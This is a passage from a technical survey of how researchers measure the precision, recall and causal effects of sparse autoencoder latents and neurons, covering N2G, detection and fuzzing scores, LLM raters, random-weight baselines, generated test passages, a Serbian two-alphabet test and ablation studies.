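Gao et al. (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used explanations that leave no room for interpretation. They were concerned about explanations that are too broad. For example, one latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still got a high simulation score. They expected such errors to become more serious as larger autoencoders produced more specific latents. Detecting these errors requires testing the explanation on a great deal of text where the latent doesn't fire, and simulating activations on that much text with GPT-4 would be extremely expensive.

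They therefore improved an existing method called Neuron to Graph (N2G), whose explanations are short sequences of tokens, some with wildcards. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of up to 16 of the latent's firings.
2. For each firing, shorten the text from the left and find the shortest ending on which the latent still fires at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each token in this ending with a meaningless padding token. If the latent still fires, turn that position into a wildcard.
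4. Insert a padding token at the start to see whether the latent depends on the position of the text.
5. Combine the resulting patterns into one explanation.

Suppose a latent fires on "moon" in "he was over the moon". If it still fires on "over the moon" but not on "the moon", the pattern is "over the moon". If other words can replace "the", the pattern becomes "over * moon", which also predicts firing on "over a moon".

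Here too, the explanation, in this case a set of patterns, is used to predict when the latent fires. Gao and colleagues define recall as the share of firings in a further sample of up to 16 that the patterns catch. Precision is the share of the patterns' predictions on which the latent fires.

One example latent, whose sample texts are full of pranks and puns, has an N2G explanation with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The latent fires almost every time a pattern in the explanation occurs, but 44% of its firings match no pattern. As a detector of these patterns, the latent therefore has a recall of 97% and a precision of 56%. Another latent fires in dates, time stamps and long strings of digits. Its explanation has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so the patterns are almost useless for predicting when it fires.

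N2G can only express very simple patterns, so the second result may not mean that the latent is polysemantic. A few token sequences could not describe a latent that responds to the third digit of an identifier or to times in the evening. For a latent that responds to English idioms, N2G would learn only the phrases in its sample, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and miss every other idiom. Its precision could be close to 1 and its recall close to 0, even though the explanation "idioms" would be right nearly every time. A good N2G score is therefore much more informative about a latent than a bad one.

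The figures for single latents are also rough. If 9 of 16 firings match, which is 56%, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 33% to 77%. Averages over many latents are more reliable. For GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that:

- Latents were generally easier to explain in autoencoders with more latents in total and fewer active at a time.
- TopK autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the N2G recall of ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar L0, with at least 0.9 times the precision.
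- Earlier layers were easier to explain than later ones.

The second finding probably reflects a property of the latents themselves. N2G recall is the share of a latent's firings that match its patterns. The researchers conclude that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings, since the TopK rule sets most weak activations to zero.

The other two findings are harder to interpret as measures of quality. A higher L0 made the patterns worse, but as long as L0 stayed well below the number of dimensions, it also made latents better at 61 classification tasks and gave them more specific effects on the model's output. Later layers also did better on both measures, despite being harder to explain. So latents that are easy to describe with token patterns may respond to simpler things. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and an L0 of 512 scored well because many of its latents fired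 on a large share of tokens, which makes "always fires" a good explanation.

Gao and colleagues also ran a test that gives more weight to strong and frequent firings. They replaced the latents' real activations with the values that the N2G explanations predicted, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from these, and measured how well GPT-2 could still predict text. Larger and sparser autoencoders did better on this test too. But the researchers say that a large fraction of random firings, especially in the autoencoders for GPT-4, are not yet monosemantic enough.

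### Detection and fuzzing

N2G takes little compute but can't describe an idiom. Simulation can use any explanation that can be put into words, but it needs a prediction for every token. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), larger models could require explanations for hundreds of millions or even billions of latents, so the compute needed for each one matters a great deal. Detection and fuzzing, two scoring methods that the research group EleutherAI described in a July 2024 blog post, replace the predictions for single tokens with yes-or-no questions.

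For detection, EleutherAI sorts a latent's firings by strength into ten equal groups, draws five passages from each, and adds 20 random passages in which the latent does not fire. A language model reads the explanation and five passages at a time, and decides which passages activate the latent. Fuzzing uses 70 passages that all activate the latent, with some tokens marked in each. In 50 of them, the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent, and in the other 20, they are randomly chosen tokens that do not. The model has to pick out the correctly marked passages. A model that knows only the general topic of a latent could do well at detection, but should fail at fuzzing.

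At July 2024 prices, scoring a million latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with the simulation score. EleutherAI treats this only as a sanity check, because it doesn't regard the simulation score as ground truth.

Detection also samples weak firings, which simulation on the strongest passages leaves out. The model classified weak firings less accurately, and explanations written from a latent's top examples did worse across the whole range of firing strengths than those written from a random sample of its firings. An explainer given only the strongest examples describes the latent too narrowly, so a low score can then result from the explanation even if the latent is monosemantic.

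Overly broad explanations can still score well, however. Suppose a latent fires only in "don't stop" and "can't stop", its explanation is "stop", and 1% of random passages contain "stop" in some other phrase. A model using this explanation correctly picks all 50 activating passages. Of the 20 silent ones, it wrongly picks 0.2 on average, and in about four out of five such tests it picks none. EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of activating and silent passages that the model classifies correctly, which here would be about 99.5%. But if nine out of ten occurrences of "stop" in the corpus are in other phrases, nine out of ten of the explanation's predictions of firing are wrong.

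The balanced test set uses randomly chosen passages where the latent does not fire, which EleutherAI acknowledges are poor evidence of how often an explanation falsely predicts firing. The same limitation applies to the accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report against random text. EleutherAI also tried passages that activate similar latents as harder negatives, but considered this approach unfinished because similar latents often fire together. Fuzzing does not solve the problem either, because the scoring model did badly at recognising wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens.

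Some latents fail all of these tests for a different reason. One latent in a Pythia model fires on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common, but it raises the predicted probability of "her", "she" and similar words. EleutherAI explains it as promoting gendered pronouns, which describes its effect rather than the text that activates it. A test based only on when a unit fires cannot distinguish such a latent from a meaningless one.

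### Metrics that notice a wrong label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scores themselves. Their starting point is a neuron that fires on pets. In a collection with two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires on the first three animals. The table shows how four explanations do, with the neuron as the detector. (The study has the explanation as the predictor, so its "recall" is the first column and its "precision" the second.)

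| Explanation | Share of firings that fit (neuron's precision) | Share of cases on which it fires (neuron's recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

For a neuron that fires on pets, precision is the same for "pet" as for the overly broad "animal", and recall is the same for "pet" as for the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". Evaluators often show people a neuron's strongest examples and ask whether the explanation fits. This measures only precision, so making an explanation vaguer can always improve its score.

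High precision is much weaker evidence that a unit is monosemantic when the explanation was written to fit that unit than when the context, such as Arabic script, was chosen in advance.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. In the missing labels test, they start with the correct labels for a neuron's concept and delete a random half of the positive ones. In the extra labels test, they add as many random positive labels as there were correct ones. Both changes make the labels much worse, so a reliable score should drop. We can calculate what happens for an ideal unit that fires on one token in 1,000 and matches its concept exactly:

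| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Unit's recall | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 100% | 75% | 99.95% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.95% | 99.9% |

The extra labels barely lower balanced accuracy because they fall among the tokens where the unit is silent, which outnumber the active ones 999 to 1. For a unit that fired on a quarter of all tokens, balanced accuracy would drop to 83%. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that most failures come from scores that can't handle rare concepts. This is a serious problem for autoencoders, whose latents are meant to fire rarely.

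Both tests covered real neurons in vision and language models as well as ideal ones. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons. Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that contain the concept and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of these). Balanced accuracy fell for 99% of the real neurons when labels were missing, but for only 54% when there were extra labels.

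The ordinary correlation fell for over 99% of the neurons in both tests, while the correlation on top-and-random samples fell for 88% when labels were missing and 60% when there were extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 values for explanations with very high simulation scores. The invented neuron for "2000" is a small example of the extra labels test, with "2001" as the extra label.

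Passing is a minimum requirement. Random labels are an artificial kind of mistake, but the researchers got nearly the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories. They also tested the scores on units whose function is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. A good score should rank each neuron's correct explanation above all the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, ordinary correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

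The scores that pass need labels for more than the strongest examples, and those labels are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) used three human raters per input and 180 inputs per neuron, at a cost of about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and explanation. The expected error in the correlation was still about 20% to 25%. If a latent fires on one input in 1,000, a random sample of 180 will usually contain no firings, so a study has to oversample the inputs where the latent fires and then correct for the oversampling.

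A score that passes both tests still measures the unit only indirectly, through the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues allow an explanation to join several concepts with "or", so a complete list of a polysemantic unit's contexts can get an excellent F1. An explanation that names only one of those contexts is too narrow, just as "dog" is for the pet neuron, and the score doesn't show that the first unit is polysemantic while the pet neuron is not.

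## Language models as raters and writers of test text

Character-matching rules cannot identify discussions of brain science or bugs in a program, and few documents are labeled for such concepts. Someone has to read the text on which a unit fires and judge whether it fits the concept. An autoencoder with millions of latents produces far more firings than people can read, so researchers use language models to do much of the reading. They also have language models write new test passages to find out what a unit misses.

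### Ratings by a person

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement of interpretability more than any metric they had. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons from their one-layer transformer in a blinded test. To avoid judging units by their strongest examples alone, the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 intervals of equal width and took examples from the whole range. Jermyn formed one interpretation per unit and then scored individual intervals:

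| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the tokens on which the unit fires fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of the tokens made more likely don't fit, does the size of the effect separate them from the ones that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

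An interval can get at most 14 points, since the single point for separation is available only if some tokens don't fit.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median interval of a latent got 12 points. The median neuron got 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis about it. The researchers found latents with more than 8 points quite interpretable, though they call this judgement very subjective.

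These points can't be converted into a precision, because several of the questions don't measure precision. But those questions supply at most 9 points, so an interval that scores 12 must have at least 3 of the 5 points for the tokens on which the latent fires. At least half of the latents' intervals scored 12 or more.

The rubric penalises vagueness only mildly. The interpretation "fires on text" would get no points for specificity but could still get 11 points because it fits every token. No sensible rater would propose it, but the points a somewhat vague interpretation gains by fitting more tokens can exceed the points it loses for being vague.

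Intervals of equal width also give strong activations more weight than they have in ordinary text, where most firings are usually weak. Suppose a hypothetical latent has 90% of its firings in the lowest interval, where 30% are correct, and 95% are correct in each of the other ten intervals. The average over the intervals is 89%, but the latent's precision over all firings is 36.5%. For the real latents, the average was also higher than the precision over all firings, since their stronger intervals fitted the interpretations better than their weaker ones.

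### Four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Reading by hand would not have been practical for the autoencoders that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The three autoencoders have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all of them take their input from the residual stream halfway through the model. The researchers gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, a description of a latent and a rubric for how well a piece of text matches it, with grades from irrelevant to a close match. Opus then graded about 1,000 firings for each of four latents:

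- The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires most strongly on mentions of the bridge.
- The brain sciences latent fires on neuroscience books and courses, and also on psychology and related philosophy.
- The transit infrastructure latent fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and even on wormholes.
- The tourist attractions latent fires on places such as the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

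For all four latents, Opus judged the text that strongly activated the latent to be highly consistent with its description. The researchers checked some of the grades by hand. They chose these latents because their interpretations are straightforward, which makes the grades more reliable, and they say the four are not representative.

The grades dropped as the activations got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments elsewhere. The transit latent fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for a machine part.

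How much this matters depends on how common the weak firings are. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on LessWrong, Opus rated the text at a median firing of the Golden Gate Bridge latent as irrelevant to the bridge. The critique estimates by eye, from the published graph, that fewer than 10% of the firings fit the latent's name. If so, the latent has a precision below 10% at a threshold of zero and is not monosemantic for the bridge over its full range of activation.

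Even so, a precision of 10% would be far above chance for something this rare. If one token in a million were about the bridge, the lift would be 100,000. A comment on the critique also suggests weighting each firing by its strength, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script. If the correct tenth of the firings were on average 20 times as strong as the rest, about 69% of the latent's total activation would fall on text about the bridge.

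Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone who steers the model by holding the latent at several times its usual maximum may not care about weak firings. But they matter in the critique's example, where a system is shut down whenever a latent for code errors fires. A low threshold would cause too many false alarms, and a high one would let some errors through. A user of such an alarm needs both the unweighted precision and the recall at the threshold in use.

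Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the weak activations. A weak activation may represent low confidence or a loose association, in which case counting it as an error is a little unfair. The autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, overlapping directions may interfere with each other, or the description may be slightly wrong. The researchers observed that setting weak activations to zero can improve precision at the low end without making the reconstruction much worse, which suggests that many of them carry little information.

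### Random latents against neurons

The four hand-picked latents show that precise latents exist in a large model, but not that they are common. Templeton and colleagues therefore had Opus grade the firings of randomly chosen latents and of randomly chosen neurons in the preceding layer. The latents' firings fitted their descriptions significantly better than the neurons' did. The researchers also read a random sample of 50 latents and 50 neurons themselves, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

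This is better evidence about typical latents than the four examples. However, as with the explanations in the previous section, a low grade can come from a poor description as well as a polysemantic unit, so the comparison may exaggerate how polysemantic the neurons are.

The researchers also checked whether the latents just copy single neurons. For 82% of the latents they tested, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. According to the critique, 0.3 is very high, because unrelated random units in its simulation had correlations of 0.02 or less. A correlation of 0.3 is strong evidence that a neuron and a latent have something in common, but by the square-root formula for rare events it could mean that each fires on only 30% of the tokens on which the other does, in which case the neuron could not replace the latent.

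### Near misses written by hand

A rater who reads a latent's firings can only compare them with the description at hand. Researchers can rule out other descriptions by writing pairs of texts that differ in a single respect. Templeton and colleagues did this for a latent that fires on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. The latent also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on typos in English prose, which rules out a general typo detector, but it did fire on division by zero and invalid function inputs, so it isn't limited to typos in code.

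Another latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on a function called "bar" when "bar" performed addition but not when it performed multiplication. It also fired when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. No list of tokens could predict when the latent fires, since the name is the same each time.

Such tests are good for choosing between descriptions, but they don't measure precision. According to the critique, the code error latent also fires on many things that aren't code errors. A few well-chosen examples can't show how often this happens in ordinary text. The tests are also of little help in measuring recall. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other latents represent other kinds of code error.

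### Transformers with random weights

High ratings could also reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues checked this with the autoencoder they trained on a copy of their transformer with shuffled weights. Besides the single-token latents mentioned earlier, it had latents that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers found no interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the text alone would, although they based this on looking through the latents.

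Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison with scores and much larger models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in these versions:

| Version | What the autoencoder's input comes from |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Initial | The model as it was before any training |
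| Re-randomised (two versions) | The trained model with random numbers of the same mean and variance in place of its weights, with or without the original token embeddings |
| Control | The trained model, with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token |

(An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the start of the network.) Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 random latents from each autoencoder and then took the fuzzing test described in the previous section.

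In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues say that explanation scores had also distinguished Bricken and colleagues' random one-layer transformer from the trained one, so the two studies don't conflict. The newer study's title is a little too broad, though, since its claim covers many settings but not all.

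The likely reason is that a network with random weights still starts from the same vector every time it receives the token "span", so an autoencoder can learn a latent for that token. Such a latent can have perfect precision and recall for "span". Any fair rater would correctly give it full marks, because it is monosemantic, but those marks aren't evidence that training taught the network anything. When the control breaks the link between a token and its vector, the scores fall sharply.

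Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the versions. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

This entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was lower and did not rise like this. High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because the control's latents also had high entropy. A latent is more likely to reflect something learned if it scores well and fires on a wide range of tokens.

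Heap and colleagues tested written explanations, not grades like those from Opus, but Opus would presumably also give top grades to a single-token latent such as one for "span". Unlike any single-token latent, the Golden Gate Bridge latent can fire on text about the bridge in several languages and scripts, and even on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

### Why recall is harder to measure

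Ratings of firings don't measure misses, because the rater never reads text on which the unit doesn't fire. Templeton and colleagues also tried to measure recall, but could not find a rigorous method that worked at scale. They say this is because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias, and because a latent may represent something narrower than its description. If a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent represented the bridge as a tourist sight, it should not fire on an article about the bridge's steel. The researchers expect this problem to get worse as concepts get more abstract.

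A language model could search ordinary text for the concept instead of writing test passages, but for rare concepts it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose that one passage in 100,000 is about the concept and that the rater wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the others. It then accepts about 100 wrong passages for every right one, so a flawless latent would have a measured recall of only about 1%. The same rater would cause little error when grading the latent's firings, because the concept is much more common among them.

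As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly on each sentence and had the highest average activation of all latents. But the check used only a handful of sentences, and an encyclopedia's opening definition is a very easy case. The critique proposes searching a large corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and recording how often the latent fires on it. It calls this a test of specificity, but the test would measure recall. Like the rule for Arabic script, the search would take little effort and avoid rating errors, though it would cover only explicit mentions in English.

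### Concepts with no latent of their own

Even a perfect measurement of a latent's recall gives no information about concepts for which the autoencoder has no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it occurs in text. The largest autoencoder has about 12 million latents that ever fire, and a concept that occurred about once in 12 million tokens had a roughly even chance of having its own latent. By this rule of thumb, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion latents that ever fire.

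Information can be present even when no single latent is dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But each latent on its own would have low precision for New York City.

Feature splitting occurs here too. One San Francisco latent in the smallest autoencoder corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Detecting every mention of San Francisco with the largest autoencoder would probably require all eleven.

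The critique also reports that its author found related latents in the largest autoencoder for only seven of the 22 safety-related latents listed for the smallest. A commenter replies that the published lists are not exhaustive and is fairly confident that the largest autoencoder contains more matches. The low count is therefore stronger evidence that particular latents are hard to find than that they don't exist.

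### Test passages written by a model

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the problem of bad descriptions by not using any. Their method has four steps:

1. They run the model on 2 million tokens of ordinary text and collect 15 passages on which a latent fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random sample in which stronger firings have a higher chance of selection. Each passage includes ten tokens before the firing and ten after it.
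2. They give the 15 passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new passages that share whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways that the examples vary.
3. They run the model on ten new passages.
4. They calculate the share of the new passages on which the latent fires.

A latent's sensitivity is the share of newly written passages that activate it. In early experiments, adding automatic descriptions of the latents to the prompt produced passages that activated them less often, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general.

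This method measures recall within a context defined by the latent's own firings, whereas the researchers chose the context in the tests on Arabic script and first letters. A latent that fires only on "don't stop" would have low recall for the word "stop", but its sensitivity could be 100%, because its 15 examples and the new passages would all contain "don't stop". A narrow latent can therefore score well, and the score falls only when the latent fails to fire on text that fits its own examples. Absorption is one cause of such failures, but the test easily misses them when they affect only a few words. If a latent for words that start with S missed only "short", ten new passages would probably not include that word.

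Tian and colleagues first applied the method to a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about a million latents and an L0 of 107. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that fired at least 15 times in the 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their own examples after the researchers cut those examples to length.

Of the 1,347 latents with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The researchers say that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, which is true as a count but could overstate how common the problem is among the latents tested. Across all 2,061 latents, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24, so a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a latent has few misses.

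With only ten passages per latent, some latents will score low by chance. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8 and the passages were independent, we would expect about 44 latents to score 0.5 or less, but practically none to score 0.2 or less. The 23 worst latents are therefore a more reliable finding than the 82.

### Are the new passages really similar?

A latent might not activate because GPT-4.1-mini misunderstood the examples. To test this, human annotators read several of a latent's real examples and one further passage, without knowing that passage's source. They looked only at latents with high interpretability scores.

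| Source of the further passage | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New passage on which the latent did not fire | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
| Real example of the same latent | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| New passage for a different latent | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

Only one of the 62 silent passages seemed unrelated to the examples. The samples are small, but if the writing model were the main problem, we would expect a much larger gap than the one between 79% and 83%. The new passages were also not just copies of the real examples, since they shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example slightly less often than two real examples did with each other.

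People may still overlook what affects whether a latent fires. Its activation on a token can depend only on that token and the text before it. In about 30% of the new passages, at most five tokens came before the one that should have activated the latent, and latents failed to fire on such passages more often. The researchers list eight interpretable latents that fired on none of their new passages. For three of these, they suspect the problem was the passages, which began immediately with the activating text.

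### Wider autoencoders and the effect of the filters

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope autoencoders of different sizes. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. At each size, sensitivity was higher for autoencoders with a higher L0, which agrees with the results on synthetic data and first letters. Both trends remained when the researchers corrected for how often the latents fire.

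One would expect this decline if the latents of larger autoencoders take over cases from each other, as the base64 latents did, but the test doesn't identify the cause.

The filters complicate the comparison. One requires latents to fire on their own shortened examples, which excluded 51% of the latents examined at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. It probably removes many latents that depend on a longer stretch of text, including some of the more abstract ones. The other removes rare latents. The averages therefore describe fairly common latents with fairly local triggers, and they cover a different share of each autoencoder. The decline still appeared at every cut-off that Tian and colleagues tried for the shortened examples.

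For the smaller autoencoders in *SAEBench*, the filter on shortened examples matters even more. Tian and colleagues report lower sensitivity in larger autoencoders for all seven architectures, including Matryoshka. Before filtering, their average sensitivity on Gemma 2 2B falls from 0.92 with about 4,000 latents to 0.88 with 16,000 and about 0.83 with 65,000. After filtering, all three averages are 0.98. Nearly all of the decline in these autoencoders seems to come from latents that often fail to activate on their own shortened examples. Some of these latents may have real gaps, while others may need more context than the short passages provide.

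### The same meaning in two alphabets

The new passages imitate the examples closely, so a high sensitivity doesn't show that a latent would respond to the same content in a different form. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from one alphabet to the other without changing any words. A latent that responds to the content of a sentence should therefore respond the same way in either alphabet.

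Karne took 300 sentences from a set of professional translations in English, Russian and Serbian, and used a program to produce a Latin-script version of the Serbian text. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each English sentence and translated the paraphrase into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers checked every paraphrase and corrected 4% of those in English, 9% in Russian and 29% in Serbian.

The main tests used Gemma 3 27B and a published set of autoencoders with 16,384 latents each. Karne selected pairs of a latent and a sentence for which the latent fires on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and for which the latent's automatic label describes content, such as "political leaders", instead of spelling or language. The miss rate is the share of these pairs in which the latent doesn't fire on another version of the same sentence. It is one minus the recall for that version:

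| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate / Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the latents fired on 93% of the English paraphrases but only 65% of the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. For example, a latent labelled "political leaders" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a leader called Hu, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

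The selection makes the figures for English and Russian look better, because every latent had already fired on another version of the sentence in those languages. It doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet, so the comparison between the two is the most convincing part of the study. The alphabets show no clear difference at layer 16, but at layer 53 the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.23 to 1.48.

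Karne suggests that latents work best on forms that are common in the training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian, and Serbian websites seem to use the Latin alphabet more often than Cyrillic. Miss rates are higher for the less common forms, but with only four versions to compare, this is weak evidence. Cyrillic also splits Serbian words into about 15% more tokens. This is probably not the main cause, because the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the active latents of the two versions overlapped.

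Larger models did better on Serbian. When all labels came from Gemini, the average miss rate over the two alphabets at the deepest layer tested was 54% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, 33% for the 12-billion version and 26% for the 27-billion version. But the two larger models still missed Cyrillic about a third more often than Latin script.

Karne counts a latent as firing only if it is active on the last token of the sentence. A latent for politicians might fire on the politician's name and be inactive by the full stop, so these rates don't measure recall over whole sentences. Some of the latents are also not very selective. Those at layer 16 fired on about 22% of unrelated sentences, compared with about 5% at layer 53. Karne also notes that a more general latent may fire in place of the inactive one, so the model may not have lost the content.

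The labels are the weakest part of the test. Karne examined 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" had entered the test through a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In roughly four out of ten cases, the labelled concept wasn't in the sentence, so the latent hadn't missed it, and the English and Russian versions must have activated the latent for some other reason. This weakens the miss rates as measurements of recall for the labelled concepts. It doesn't affect the comparison of the alphabets, because the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian sentence have the same words and meaning, whatever the latent responds to.

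## Ablation and steering tests

A latent can have perfect precision and recall for Arabic script without affecting the model's output, because both metrics depend only on when the latent fires. If no later part of the network responded to the latent's direction, the model would predict the same text with or without it.

The risk is greater for latents because an autoencoder trains only on the network's activations, not its output. Bricken and colleagues point out that a latent could therefore reflect a pattern in the training text that is irrelevant to how the network works. For neurons, Huang and colleagues distinguish between a concept the model encodes and one it uses. Telling these apart requires changing the unit's activation and checking whether the output changes as expected.

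### Three ways to change an activation

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the unit to zero | Predictions get worse where the context is present |
| Pinning, or clamping | Fixes the unit at a high value | The context appears in the model's output |
| Swapping | Gives the unit its value from another input | The output changes to fit the other input |

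For a neuron, this means replacing one number. A latent isn't part of the network, so the change has to go through the decoder. Templeton and colleagues split the activation vector $x$ into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, change one latent in the reconstruction, and leave the error as it is. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, fixing it at the value $v$ gives

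$$x' = x + (v - f_i)\,d_i$$

Ablation is the case $v = 0$. The value can also be negative, although the encoder never produces negative activations. Researchers call it steering when they set $v$ to influence what the model writes.

### Removing a unit

Bricken and colleagues first used the network's weights to estimate the effect of the Arabic script latent. They multiplied its direction by the weights that lead to the output to approximate how much the latent changes each token's logit. Most tokens had values near zero, but a small group had much higher values and consisted mainly of Arabic characters and fragments of them. This kind of estimate can be too high, for example if other latents make Arabic tokens extremely unlikely whenever this one fires.

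They therefore also ran the model with the latent set to zero. In a short passage where it had been active on every token, the predictions of all tokens in Arabic script got worse, while the prediction of the full stop got better. This makes sense if the latent makes Arabic characters more likely relative to punctuation that other scripts share. The effects were larger where the latent was more active. But the test only compared strong activations with ones about half as strong, so it doesn't show what the weakest activations, which have a precision of only 25%, do to the predictions.

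Gurnee and colleagues set single context neurons to zero on every token and compared the loss across contexts. Zero is close enough to "off" for these neurons because their activation function never goes below about −0.17. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Other contexts were nearly unaffected.

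### Why a small effect may mean redundancy

An increase of 0.2% doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron fails to detect its context, because another neuron may detect the same context. Suppose two neurons each fire on exactly the French tokens, and later layers treat a token as French if either neuron fires. Each neuron has 100% precision and recall, but ablating only one has no effect because the other still fires. Ablating both stops later layers from treating any token as French.

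A larger model has more room for such duplicates, and for narrower neurons that each cover part of a context. The effect in the 6.9-billion-parameter model was 40 times smaller than in the 70-million-parameter one, and the larger model has about 43 times as many neurons. We would expect roughly this result if similar work were spread over proportionally more neurons, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

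Removing several neurons at once can test for redundancy. Gurnee and colleagues note that a sparse probe may skip important neurons that duplicate ones it has already selected, and that finding them all requires repeated searches, each excluding the neurons already found. If removing ten French neurons together did far more damage than the total from removing each separately, redundancy would be the likely explanation. If the damage stayed tiny, the neurons probably contribute little.

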